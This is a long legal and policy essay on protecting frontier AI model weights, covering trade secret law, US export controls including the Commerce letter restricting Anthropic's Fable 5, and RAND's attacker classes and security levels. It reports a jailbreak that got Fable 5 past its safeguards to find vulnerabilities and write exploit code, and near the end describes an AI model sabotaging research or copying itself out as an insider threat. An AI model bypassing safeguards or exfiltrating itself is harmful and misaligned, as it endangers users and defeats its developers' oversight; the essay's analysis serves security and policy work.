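The Eleventh Circuit's *Compulife Software Inc. v. Moses Newman* (2020) concerned information that anybody could look up, one piece at a time. Compulife sold insurance agents access to an encrypted database of life insurance premiums. It also ran a free public website that calculated quotes from the database. Some competitors hired a hacker, who used a bot (a program that sends requests automatically) to ask for every possible quote in two zip codes. The bot collected more than 43 million quotes in four days, which would have taken people thousands of hours.

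The trial judge rejected the claim over the bot because each quote was available to the public. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that the database as a whole was secret and that taking enough individual quotes amounts to taking the database. Compulife had implicitly allowed visitors to collect as many quotes as a human could. Using a bot to collect far more might be improper, just as it was improper to photograph DuPont's plant from above. The court added that if an owner's precautions are reasonable, it does not matter that the defendant found a way round them. A method may be improper even if the owner did nothing to guard against it.

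Compulife won the new trial that followed. In *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Moses Newman* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit upheld awards of about $184,000 in compensation and $368,000 in punitive damages, even though the public website did not limit how many quotes a visitor could request. Compulife had also failed to check the story of a defendant who got access by emailing to say that he had an account through a licensed customer. The judges remarked that perhaps Compulife should have had a second-factor check, but they were satisfied with its encryption, licences and other security. They stressed that scraping, the automated collection of data from websites, is often legitimate. But these defendants had copied Compulife's code to make the bot's requests work, which the judges considered deceptive.

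Compulife also sued under Florida's anti-hacking statute, but that claim failed in 2020 because the statute applies only to computers behind a technological barrier. The same conduct still violated a trade secret statute.

Critics objected from the start. McCarthy's *A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring* (2020) pointed out that two other federal courts had recently limited liability for scraping under the federal anti-hacking law. IPWatchdog's *‘Improper Means’* (2020) called the reasoning flawed and doubted that information scraped from a public website could be a trade secret. Their concern about certainty is fair, since nobody can say how many quotes a bot may collect before browsing becomes misappropriation. The trial court could only estimate that the defendants had taken between 3 million and 43.5 million quotes.

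One defendant asked the Supreme Court to review the case, arguing that the federal act exempts all lawful means of acquisition. Florida's definition of improper means has no such exemption. The Supreme Court declined in February 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Skips Review of Trade Secret Web-Scraping Case* (2025). The Eleventh Circuit had noticed the difference in wording but assumed it did not affect the case, so a court elsewhere could still decide that it matters.

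### Why a stronger thief does not raise the standard

None of these courts required the owner's security to match the thief's abilities. Sachdev cites similar rulings. A Florida federal court held that measures can be reasonable even if they fail, and a Maryland court held that the federal act does not require the best security available.

Trade secret law deals with capable thieves differently, by holding them liable. If owners lost their rights whenever somebody defeated their security, the most skilful spies would be the hardest to sue. Companies would also spend money on security that they could have spent on research, which worried the judges in both DuPont and Rockwell.

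This reasoning assumes that the owner can find the thief and win an effective remedy. DuPont could sue the photographers, who worked in the same town as the plant. A foreign intelligence service is unlikely to answer a claim in a Texas court, and damages cannot make a weights file secret again once someone has posted it online. Letting owners take only modest precautions makes sense if courts will hold thieves liable afterwards, but much less sense if the likely thief is beyond the courts' reach.

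### What courts ask of digital safeguards

US courts have given developers little guidance on digital security. Sachdev, drawing on a guide for federal judges, reports that no bright-line test determines how many or what kinds of safeguards are reasonable. Judges deciding early motions commonly accept general statements about a company's security and may refer to a firewall without asking what type it is or how well it works.

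The legal scholars Hrdy and Lemley, whom Sachdev cites, observe that confidentiality agreements and stamps cost little and that courts often accept them. In Nevada, marking information "Confidential" in a reasonably noticeable way creates a presumption that the owner made reasonable efforts, which the other side can rebut only with clear and convincing evidence. Plaintiffs can still fail to meet the requirement. In 2024 a federal court in Illinois dismissed a claim about cryptocurrency because the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged reasonable measures.

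Sachdev wants courts to look more closely, starting with the value of the secret, where and how the owner stores it, and who may want it. Possible attackers include employees, competitors, bots and "advanced persistent threats", meaning intruders who run a long campaign and may go unnoticed for much of it. Courts would then examine the safeguards in detail, since a company can use encryption so badly that it offers little protection. Basic measures may be reasonable for a secret worth a few thousand dollars, but Sachdev expects more advanced ones for a secret worth millions. Owners may also have to improve their safeguards as technology changes.

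Sachdev's approach comes fairly close to a set of security levels. The weights of a leading model would belong in the highest category, so a confidentiality stamp and a shared password should not be enough to protect them. But that category starts in the millions of dollars and has no upper limit, so it could include both a valuable customer list and a model that cost nearly $200 million to train. The categories are also based on a secret's value to its owner. A court following this approach would therefore expect less protection for an outdated model as its commercial value fell, even though the model might still help a criminal write malicious software.

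Openly releasing model weights ends their trade secret protection. Posner compared taking a secret that is already public to stealing property that its owner has in fact abandoned. A licence restricting the use of published weights does not make them secret again. Even a careful developer may lose protection if a thief publishes the weights and they become generally known.

### Is distillation reverse engineering?

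A thief who breaks into a server and copies the weights has used improper means by any definition. Distillation is harder to classify, because the distiller gets only answers the developer chose to provide. In *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (May 2026), Tishler found no published decision directly on point.

The distiller's best argument is that querying a model to learn how it behaves is reverse engineering. The distiller paid for access, studied the product and built a competitor, all of which the law normally permits. The developer can reply that it sold only the model's answers. On this view, as Tishler explains, the distiller is extracting something the developer chose not to release, rather than taking apart a product it bought.

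Tishler thinks a court could easily use the Compulife ruling against distillers, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. The Compulife court relied on the fact that a bot could collect far more data than a person, whereas APIs are meant for software, and a developer that sells API access has agreed to answer queries at machine speed. Compulife's competitors also obtained data from the secret database itself, while a distiller ends up with different weights that produce similar behaviour. Parameter extraction is closer to Compulife on this second point, because Carlini and colleagues recovered a layer of the actual weights from each of two OpenAI models.

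OpenAI's terms of service forbid customers to use its models' answers to develop "imitation frontier AI models", and Anthropic's contain similar restrictions. Tishler considers it an open question whether breaking such a term turns reverse engineering into misappropriation. The developer could sue for breach of contract, but a trade secret claim is more difficult because the federal definition of improper means includes breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, and a promise not to train a rival model is not a promise to keep anything secret. Developers may have a stronger claim in the EU, where, under the directive's recitals, reverse engineering a lawfully acquired product is lawful unless a contract provides otherwise.

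A developer has a stronger argument when a customer lied than when it only sent many queries or broke the terms of service, because the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means. A company that opens accounts under false names, as Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing, will struggle to present itself as an ordinary customer studying a product. Asking customers who they are therefore gives a developer some legal protection even if the check is easy to fool, because anyone who evades it has to lie.

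Even then, the developer would have to prove that the other company used the answers for training. Elon Musk, testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and said that using other AI models to validate one's own was standard practice. As Tishler notes, a company that is only testing its model also sends many queries and saves the answers, so testing and distillation can look alike from outside. The other company may be the only one that has evidence of training.

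If the distiller openly releases its model, a startup may build a product on it without knowing that the model was distilled from somebody else's. The federal act applies to people who knew or had reason to know that a secret was acquired improperly, but Tishler finds it unclear how much a company must investigate before using weights that anyone can download.

### The AI cases so far

The best-known AI trade secret cases concern employees rather than hackers. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors said he copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Ding had access to Google's systems for his job, so security aimed only at outsiders would not have stopped him.

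Companies have also sued each other over departing staff. xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining its secrets through former xAI employees, but a California federal judge dismissed the case in June 2026 and did not let xAI amend its complaint again. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. Because the dismissal was based on the allegations about OpenAI's knowledge and conduct, it does not clarify how well an AI company must protect its secrets.

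In July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, its acquired hardware startup io Products, and two former Apple employees. Apple alleged a scheme to use its confidential information to speed up OpenAI's move into consumer hardware (Law360, *Apple Sues OpenAI Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft*). In August, Apple said that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information (Law360, *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*). In October, OpenAI alleged that one of its own former employees had given Apple files about an unreleased AI product, and it asked the judge for time to investigate and possibly file counterclaims (Law360, *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*).

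None of these cases involves an outsider who broke in and copied a weights file. The lack of such lawsuits does not show that these thefts are rare, because a developer that lost its weights to an unidentified foreign group would have nobody to sue, while an employee who leaves for a competitor is much easier to find.

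## Export control law: controlled recipients, published technology and encryption

Export control law requires a licence before technology may reach certain foreign governments and companies. Trade secret law instead compensates the owner afterwards, but the owner can rarely bring these recipients before a court. The United States has two main sets of export control rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military uses. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and the technical data needed to design, make or operate them.

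Both apply to information as well as physical goods. The EAR define "technology" as information, in tangible or intangible form, needed to develop, produce or use an item.

### What counts as an export

Under the EAR, sending technology out of the United States is an export, whether someone carries it abroad or transmits it electronically. The EAR also cover sending it from one foreign country to another and transferring it to someone else within a foreign country.

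An export can take place inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person counts as exporting it to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons. If an engineer in California explains a controlled chip design to an Indian colleague on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India.

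Whether the deemed export rule covers access to model weights depends largely on what counts as a "release". BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release. Potential access to technology is not a release either, because it does not reveal the technology. The deemed export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people cannot readily understand. A developer might argue that weights resemble object code, because nobody can tell what a model can do by reading them. According to the Harvard Law Review, however, access to weights is probably a release of technology, because the weights and the architecture together make up the whole working model.

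Technology that is already public generally falls outside the EAR. To count as "published", it must be available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, and a website open to everyone can qualify. For encryption software, BIS gives free apps posted online as a common example. The ITAR's equivalent, "public domain", is narrower and depends on listed channels such as bookshops, public libraries and university research of a kind ordinarily published. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that both exemptions exist for a practical reason, since controlling widely available information would be futile and would hinder legitimate research.

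The exemption depends on whether the information is public, however dangerous it may be. A developer might need a licence to send closed weights to a company in China, but that company could download them without one if the developer published them.

### How the rules identify an adversary

Export control law can allow information to be shared with one recipient but not another. In Just Security's example, a transfer to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, the same transfer to a South African in the United States may be a deemed export, and the law may prohibit it altogether for a Russian in Russia. BIS sorts countries into groups for this purpose. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

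Licence requirements can also depend on the intended use. Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in certain countries. An exporter must therefore find out who the customer is, where they are and what they plan to do with the item.

These rules do not require an estimate of the adversary's budget or skill, and the few figures in them mostly describe the item or the amount supplied. In November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule, written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, on remote access to advanced chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. This threshold limits how much computing power an adversary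 can rent, but a developer cannot use it to estimate how much an attacker will have.

The security measures that export law does lead to are also based on nationality. Universities, national laboratories and defence companies use "technology control plans" to keep controlled information from unauthorised staff. Just Security recommends such plans for AI companies, including logs of employees' use of internal models, staff screening, physical and digital security, training and regular audits. Most of these measures would also help against a dishonest employee, but a plan that only separated foreign from American staff would not stop a US citizen from selling the weights.

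### The encryption provision

One part of the export rules depends on what an adversary can do. BIS's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers* allows a company to send or store encrypted unclassified technology abroad without this counting as an export, if the company meets conditions on the cryptography, the keys and the place of storage. The ITAR has a similar but not identical provision, eCFR's *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*.

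| Condition | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | Modules that comply with the US standard FIPS 140-2 or its successors, with key management and other controls that follow current US guidance, or other means at least as effective | The same standard and guidance, or other means with a strength at least comparable to 128 bits |
| Path | Encrypted all the way from the sender, or the sender's in-country security boundary, to the recipient or the recipient's boundary | The same |
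| Keys | No third party may receive the means of decryption | The same |
| Place | No intentional storage in a D:5 country | No intentional storage in a proscribed country, and no sending from one or intentionally to a person in one |
| Recipient | No further limit in this provision | The sender, a US person in the United States, or someone with authorisation |

Under both versions, having access to the encrypted file does not count as a release. Data that only passes through a country over the internet does not count as stored there. A hostile state's telephone company could therefore carry and copy the whole file without the sender having exported anything.

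The provision therefore implies an attacker who can obtain the encrypted file but cannot break approved encryption and does not have the key. The ITAR figure shows how much computing power this attacker would need to find the key by guessing. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would take more than ten trillion years to try them all. No attacker could do that, so the regulators could set a single standard without deciding whether the attacker is a student or an intelligence service. An engineer can check compliance with that standard, much as an inspector can check a drug safe against the required burglary times.

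The storage conditions suggest that regulators did not fully trust the encryption. If nobody could ever read the file, it would not matter whether the disk was in Beijing or Boston, but a government that has the disk can wait for a better attack or pressure someone who knows the key. The list of forbidden places also reflects foreign policy rather than technical ability. The ITAR text that JD Supra compared with the EAR version named the Russian Federation in addition to the proscribed countries, and the current text no longer mentions it separately.

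The provision works best for model weights in storage or in transit. A company can encrypt a backup, keep the key and store the backup in a permitted country. It cannot run the model while the weights are encrypted, because ordinary computers need the unencrypted numbers to do the calculations. The provision does not require encryption inside the sender's or recipient's own security boundary, which is where the thief in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* finds the unencrypted weights. A developer that rents servers and gives the cloud company the keys cannot rely on the provision.

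The provision also does little to address future weaknesses in encryption. The reference to "successors" lets the approved standard change, but an adversary who copied a file encrypted under the old standard still has that copy, and researchers do find new weaknesses in widely used cryptography. The provision also does not require anyone to encrypt. It offers a way to store technology abroad without a licence, which a developer does not need if it keeps its weights in the United States, away from foreign persons.

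### A control on weights that nobody enforced

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, it was the first US export rule to put model weights on the control list, under the new classification 4E091. The classification covered the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, but not published weights.

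This threshold is based on the model rather than the attacker. Developers can apply it easily because they know roughly how much computing they used, but it is only a proxy for what a thief could do with the weights. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing, those models fall below the threshold.

Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes a worldwide licensing system in which restrictions varied with the perceived risk of each group of countries. The rule also revised an existing scheme that let approved data centres receive advanced chips more easily if they met security conditions. In this scheme, BIS did address how well the holder must protect what it receives. BIS also warned companies to treat certain training of controlled models as a sign of possible diversion, so a data centre abroad might have to check whether a customer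 could lawfully take the finished weights to its home country.

Most companies never had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, that it would not enforce it. Commerce published two versions of the announcement, one stating that it had "announced" a rescission and the other that it had "initiated" one. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit agency, concluded in May 2026 that the rule remained legally in effect, although the announcement is often described as a repeal, including by Harvard Law Review. The decision also found that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

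BIS sent the White House a final rule in February 2026 that was apparently meant to rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule, but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including classification 4E091, on 19 November 2026 as part of a new rule on remote access to chips.

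The control list entry for model weights stayed in the regulations for 22 months, and for most of that time BIS had told its officials to ignore it. The list now has no entry specifically for weights. Weights may still be technology under the EAR, but items that are not on the control list generally need a licence only for particular destinations, users or uses.

### The Fable 5 letter

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through an "is informed" letter rather than classification 4E091, which was still in the regulations. Such a letter takes effect immediately and requires a single company to get a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce had fairly regularly sent such letters to chip exporters about specific customers,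 but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

Bloomberg obtained the text of the directive, and News Times (2026) carried its report. The report quotes the demand that Anthropic apply for "an individually-validated license" before any export, including deemed exports, and mentions a threat of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that the directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic took the models offline for everybody because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

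Lutnick cited two sources of authority, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22, which concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The second is a poor basis for the letter, which applied to every foreign person in the world. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the directive exceeded the government's powers.

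The larger legal question was whether using a model through a website or API is an export at all. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had long told companies that letting foreigners use software on a US server was not an export, so long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Mayer Brown counts three advisory opinions to this effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on the BIS website when the letter arrived. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend BIS's authority to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing authority was insufficient.

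Commerce's best reply is probably that distillation makes access to a model nearly as good as having the technology itself. Harvard Law Review counters that the deemed export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled person can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it, so the possibility of laborious extraction has not been enough to make something a release. This argument is persuasive as a reading of the regulations but less so as policy. The campaigns that Anthropic and US security agencies have described were large and organised, and a rule that depends on extraction being laborious will weaken as attackers automate it.

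The same post suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exemption for published software because it had offered Fable 5 so widely. That argument looks weak because the public could only query the model. The weights never left the company's control, so the public could not pass them on.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds that the legal framework is at least plausible on its face and that the weights are the clearest fit for export control. But a control limited to the weights would have applied to Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom the company might have needed to fix whatever worried the government, and not to ordinary users, who never receive the weights.

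The government was worried about a jailbreak. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, described the result as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it named the models, so others could repeat the comparison. If the finding is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker little that other models could not already provide.

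The letter gave no test for how much help to an attacker is too much. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress asked Commerce for its technical evaluations, its criteria for lifting the restriction, and whether other models, including openly released ones, had the same capability. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

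Commerce relaxed the order for particular recipients, as is usual in export control. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a letter of 26 June that removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for named entities, after Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" and Lutnick had decided that the safeguards were appropriate. A third letter, dated 30 June, ended the requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and faster warnings about jailbreaks, and offered to work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry.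 None of these published commitments specifies how well Anthropic must protect its weights.

Legion LegalTech dropped its lawsuit once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports. The court therefore never ruled on whether access to a model is an export, and Commerce could try the same approach again.

### Controlled information in a model's answers

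Even if access to a model is not an export, an individual answer may be. The definitions of technology and technical data depend on what information can be used for, and Just Security argues that it makes no difference whether an engineer or a model wrote it. The Law Reform Institute tested this with an ITAR specialist by asking models from four leading US developers straightforward questions about several categories of weapons and related equipment, without any jailbreaks. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check that the answers were correct, so the result shows that the legal problem exists but not how useful the answers would be to a weapons programme.

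A model trained on public text will often only repeat what is published, as a developer could point out. But it can also combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, and sending an answer to one user does not make it available to the public.

The likely exporter is the company that runs the model, since it decides who gets access and what safeguards to use. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the government need not prove carelessness. According to a Just Security article, a developer would not automatically escape liability because a user had tricked the model. If so, this standard is much harsher than anything in trade secret law. Under strict liability, the developer cannot defend itself by arguing that the attacker was unusually skilled, so it is in effect liable for every attack that succeeds. It must also know each user's nationality and location,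 which users can falsify. The article questions whether anyone could comply perfectly and proposes stricter expectations for the most sensitive technologies than for ordinary dual-use ones. Neither BIS nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance when the article was published.

### If a foreign state steals the weights

Under strict liability, a developer might be liable if its weights end up on a server in a hostile country, because the technology has left the United States without a licence and the developer had charge of it. No decision or official guidance appears to settle the question.

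Strict liability under the EAR removes the need to prove fault, but somebody must still have made the export. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with authority "to determine and control the sending of items" out of the country. This wording favours the victim of a break-in. A developer that answers a query, even a deceptive one, has sent something, but a developer whose server a foreign agency has broken into has not. In that case, the agency looks much more like the person who took the technology out.

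Encryption would strengthen the developer's position. If a thief takes only a properly encrypted file and never gets the key, there is no release. The ban on storage in D:5 countries covers only intentional storage, and the developer does not intend for a thief to store the file there.

A theft may still reveal an earlier violation by the developer. Suppose a developer keeps controlled weights in a foreign data centre and relies on the encryption provision, but the data centre's operator has the key. The provision never applied, so the developer exported the weights when it sent them there and may have needed a licence. It may also have needed a licence to give a foreign employee access to controlled weights that the employee later stole. In either case, a developer that lacked a required licence would be liable for its own transfer even if nobody had stolen the weights. By contrast, a developer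 that kept its weights unencrypted on a poorly defended server in California, with only American staff, would probably not have broken any export rule if a foreign state stole them.

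## Expert judgement: RAND's attacker classes and the AI rules that name attackers

Export control law would let the developer with the poorly defended server decide how good its security should be. A rule that set the level of security itself would need to describe the attacker, and none of the three bodies of law specifies an attacker's budget or number of staff. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) gives figures for both. It sorts attackers into five classes and describes a level of protection to match each. Several AI policies now refer to it.

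### Five classes of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts: 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, four former employees of such companies, six government national security staff, six prominent information security industry figures and two insider threat specialists. RAND consulted experts to define five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5. Each covers operations up to roughly the strength shown here.

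| Class | People and skill | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the organisation |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
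| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far less money and expertise | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; the insider has significant access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and so on | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the ability to intercept communications |
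| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

The budget covers a single operation and excludes what a government has already spent on tools. OC4's $10 million is only $100,000 per person per year. RAND therefore warns against judging security by the market price of an attack. A flaw that lets someone take control of a Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has one can reuse it for much less.

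OC3 includes both a criminal gang outside the company and a disgruntled researcher inside it. RAND grouped these very different attackers because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the defences only partly overlap. The steps between classes are also uneven. An OC5 attacker has a hundred times the budget of an OC4 attacker, so a state that spends $100 million on stealing a model falls between the two classes.

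An amateur who spends $500 on AI agents that do the work of ten professionals has the budget of an OC1 attacker but the capacity of an OC3 attacker. RAND defines each class by what an operation is "comparable to", which suggests that capacity should determine the attacker's class. A developer that classified the amateur by budget would plan for too weak an attacker.

### Estimating what each class can do

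RAND next compiled 38 attack vectors, or methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights. Their nine categories cover ordinary hacking, bribery, tampering with suppliers' products and armed break-ins. RAND looked for a real case of each method working. Where it found none, it still included the method if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several testified that it had happened in secret.

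The experts estimated how likely each class was to succeed with each method. RAND showed them draft scores, collected their corrections and held workshops where they could argue in person. Most of them commented on only a minority of the methods. The final scores are rough summaries of opinion rather than calculated averages, and RAND disregarded any claim that a known attack contradicted. A few of the scores show the range:

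| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Distilling the model | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Getting a spy hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Working out weights from queries | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

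A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. "Success" means getting closer to the weights, and a thief may need several such steps to steal them. The scores are for attacks on a hypothetical average technology company with only basic security, so they are a poor guide to the odds against a well-defended AI developer.

RAND's scores also describe one attempt by one attacker. RAND treats a score of 1 as "likely infeasible", but that band includes attacks that work one time in ten. If ten attackers each have an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real attempts are not independent, since a company that has blocked one attack will often block the next for the same reason. Still, there are many amateurs, and RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can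 each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

RAND used the scores to decide which attacks matter only to developers worried about state attackers. The number of these attacks is eight in one part of the text and about a dozen in another, while the table has nine methods that score 1 for OC3 and more than 1 for a stronger class. The discrepancy is minor, but it is a reason not to treat the figures as precise.

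### How far to trust the experts

Interviews were probably the only way to learn some of this. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states, so a study based only on published cases would underestimate these states. But outsiders cannot check testimony about secret operations. More than half of the experts worked, or had worked, for companies that would have to pay for better security. This could have biased the scores in either direction, because a company wants low costs but its security team may want a bigger budget.

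The experts largely agreed about conventional hacking and the three weaker classes, but disagreed about espionage, physical intrusion, supply chains, and what OC4 and OC5 can do. Some thought the measures RAND proposes against criminals would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A middling score for OC5 may therefore be a compromise between these two views, and few experts may actually hold it.

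Most experts were highly uncertain about the AI-specific attacks, and RAND marked those scores as liable to change very rapidly. In 2024, RAND gave even OC4 attackers only a 20–40% chance of succeeding by distillation. Two years later, US security agencies accused commercial companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

RAND's estimates can help a security team identify a defence that most specialists would expect. They cannot be used to work out how likely a particular company is to prevent the theft of its weights, since RAND did not build systems to its specifications and attack them.

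### What the five security levels require

RAND matched each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5. It assigned each defence to the lowest level at which the attack it counters becomes feasible, then adjusted the lists with the experts. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

A company reaches SL1 mainly by using modern cloud services and commercial security products properly. It requires multifactor authentication, logs access to sensitive files and updates its software fairly often. At SL2, it applies basic security measures everywhere. It stores the weights only on servers, keeps the encryption keys in a dedicated system and has outsiders review its security. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks.

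SL3 is designed for an attacker who may already be inside or may know about an undiscovered flaw. Authorised staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and more than one person must approve sensitive access. The company runs an insider threat programme, sets traps for intruders and maintains two independent layers of security, so that a single failure doesn't expose the weights.

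At SL4, RAND no longer relies on software alone for the critical jobs. Hardware must limit how fast data can leave the system that stores the weights. At one megabit per second, a one-terabyte file would take about 93 days to leave, or less if a thief compressed it. RAND also wants confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area. The company must have four independent layers of security, occasionally test employees' integrity and check its investors.

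SL5 requires eight layers and protection equivalent to that given to the most sensitive US government secrets. Except when the model is serving users, the weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5, and that a company would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. RAND also defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the matching attackers or most of them, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations.

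The experts disagreed most about measures that would slow down research. Some insisted that a company must limit access to the weights to people numbering in the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about limits on output speed, which some called extremely useful and others called ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

RAND did not decide which models need which security level, so a legislator who wants to require SL4 for a certain kind of model must still explain why OC4 is the right attacker to defend against.

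### A first standard for SL5

Two years later, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) set out preliminary specifications for the highest level, SL5. It was published for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from leading AI developers. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The first version therefore concentrates on what takes years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and trained staff.

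The assumed attacker is OC5, and the standard applies mainly to a company close to automating AI research, where a model may be worth more for internal work than for sale to customers. This helps explain a design that no chatbot provider could use for its public service. The whole research network has no external connections, and the weights are kept inside it in more isolated "weight enclaves", each in a single building. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to stop the weights from leaving even if every other defence fails. Larger transfers between enclaves must be made on encrypted disks, which could rule out training one model across several sites.

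The buildings follow parts of the US government's rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence, including shielding against radio signals that leak from equipment. Only people with the highest of five levels of vetting can enter the secure area unescorted, and people there work in pairs. Chips are harder to secure. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the isolation features of Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor, and that commercial chip makers leave physical attacks out of their threat models. Designing better security into a chip takes years, so developers would have to persuade the manufacturers to start early.

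The standard also covers an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company, an attacker missing from RAND's five classes. The task force treats such a model as a kind of insider. It expects many of the defences against states to help, but has not yet written any specifically for this threat.

The task force doesn't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government powers, or whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an adversary has tampered with. It is also unsure whether a state could break into encrypted long-distance links. These doubts concern measures the standard relies on, so even full compliance would not prove that a company could withstand OC5.

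### Protecting what researchers know

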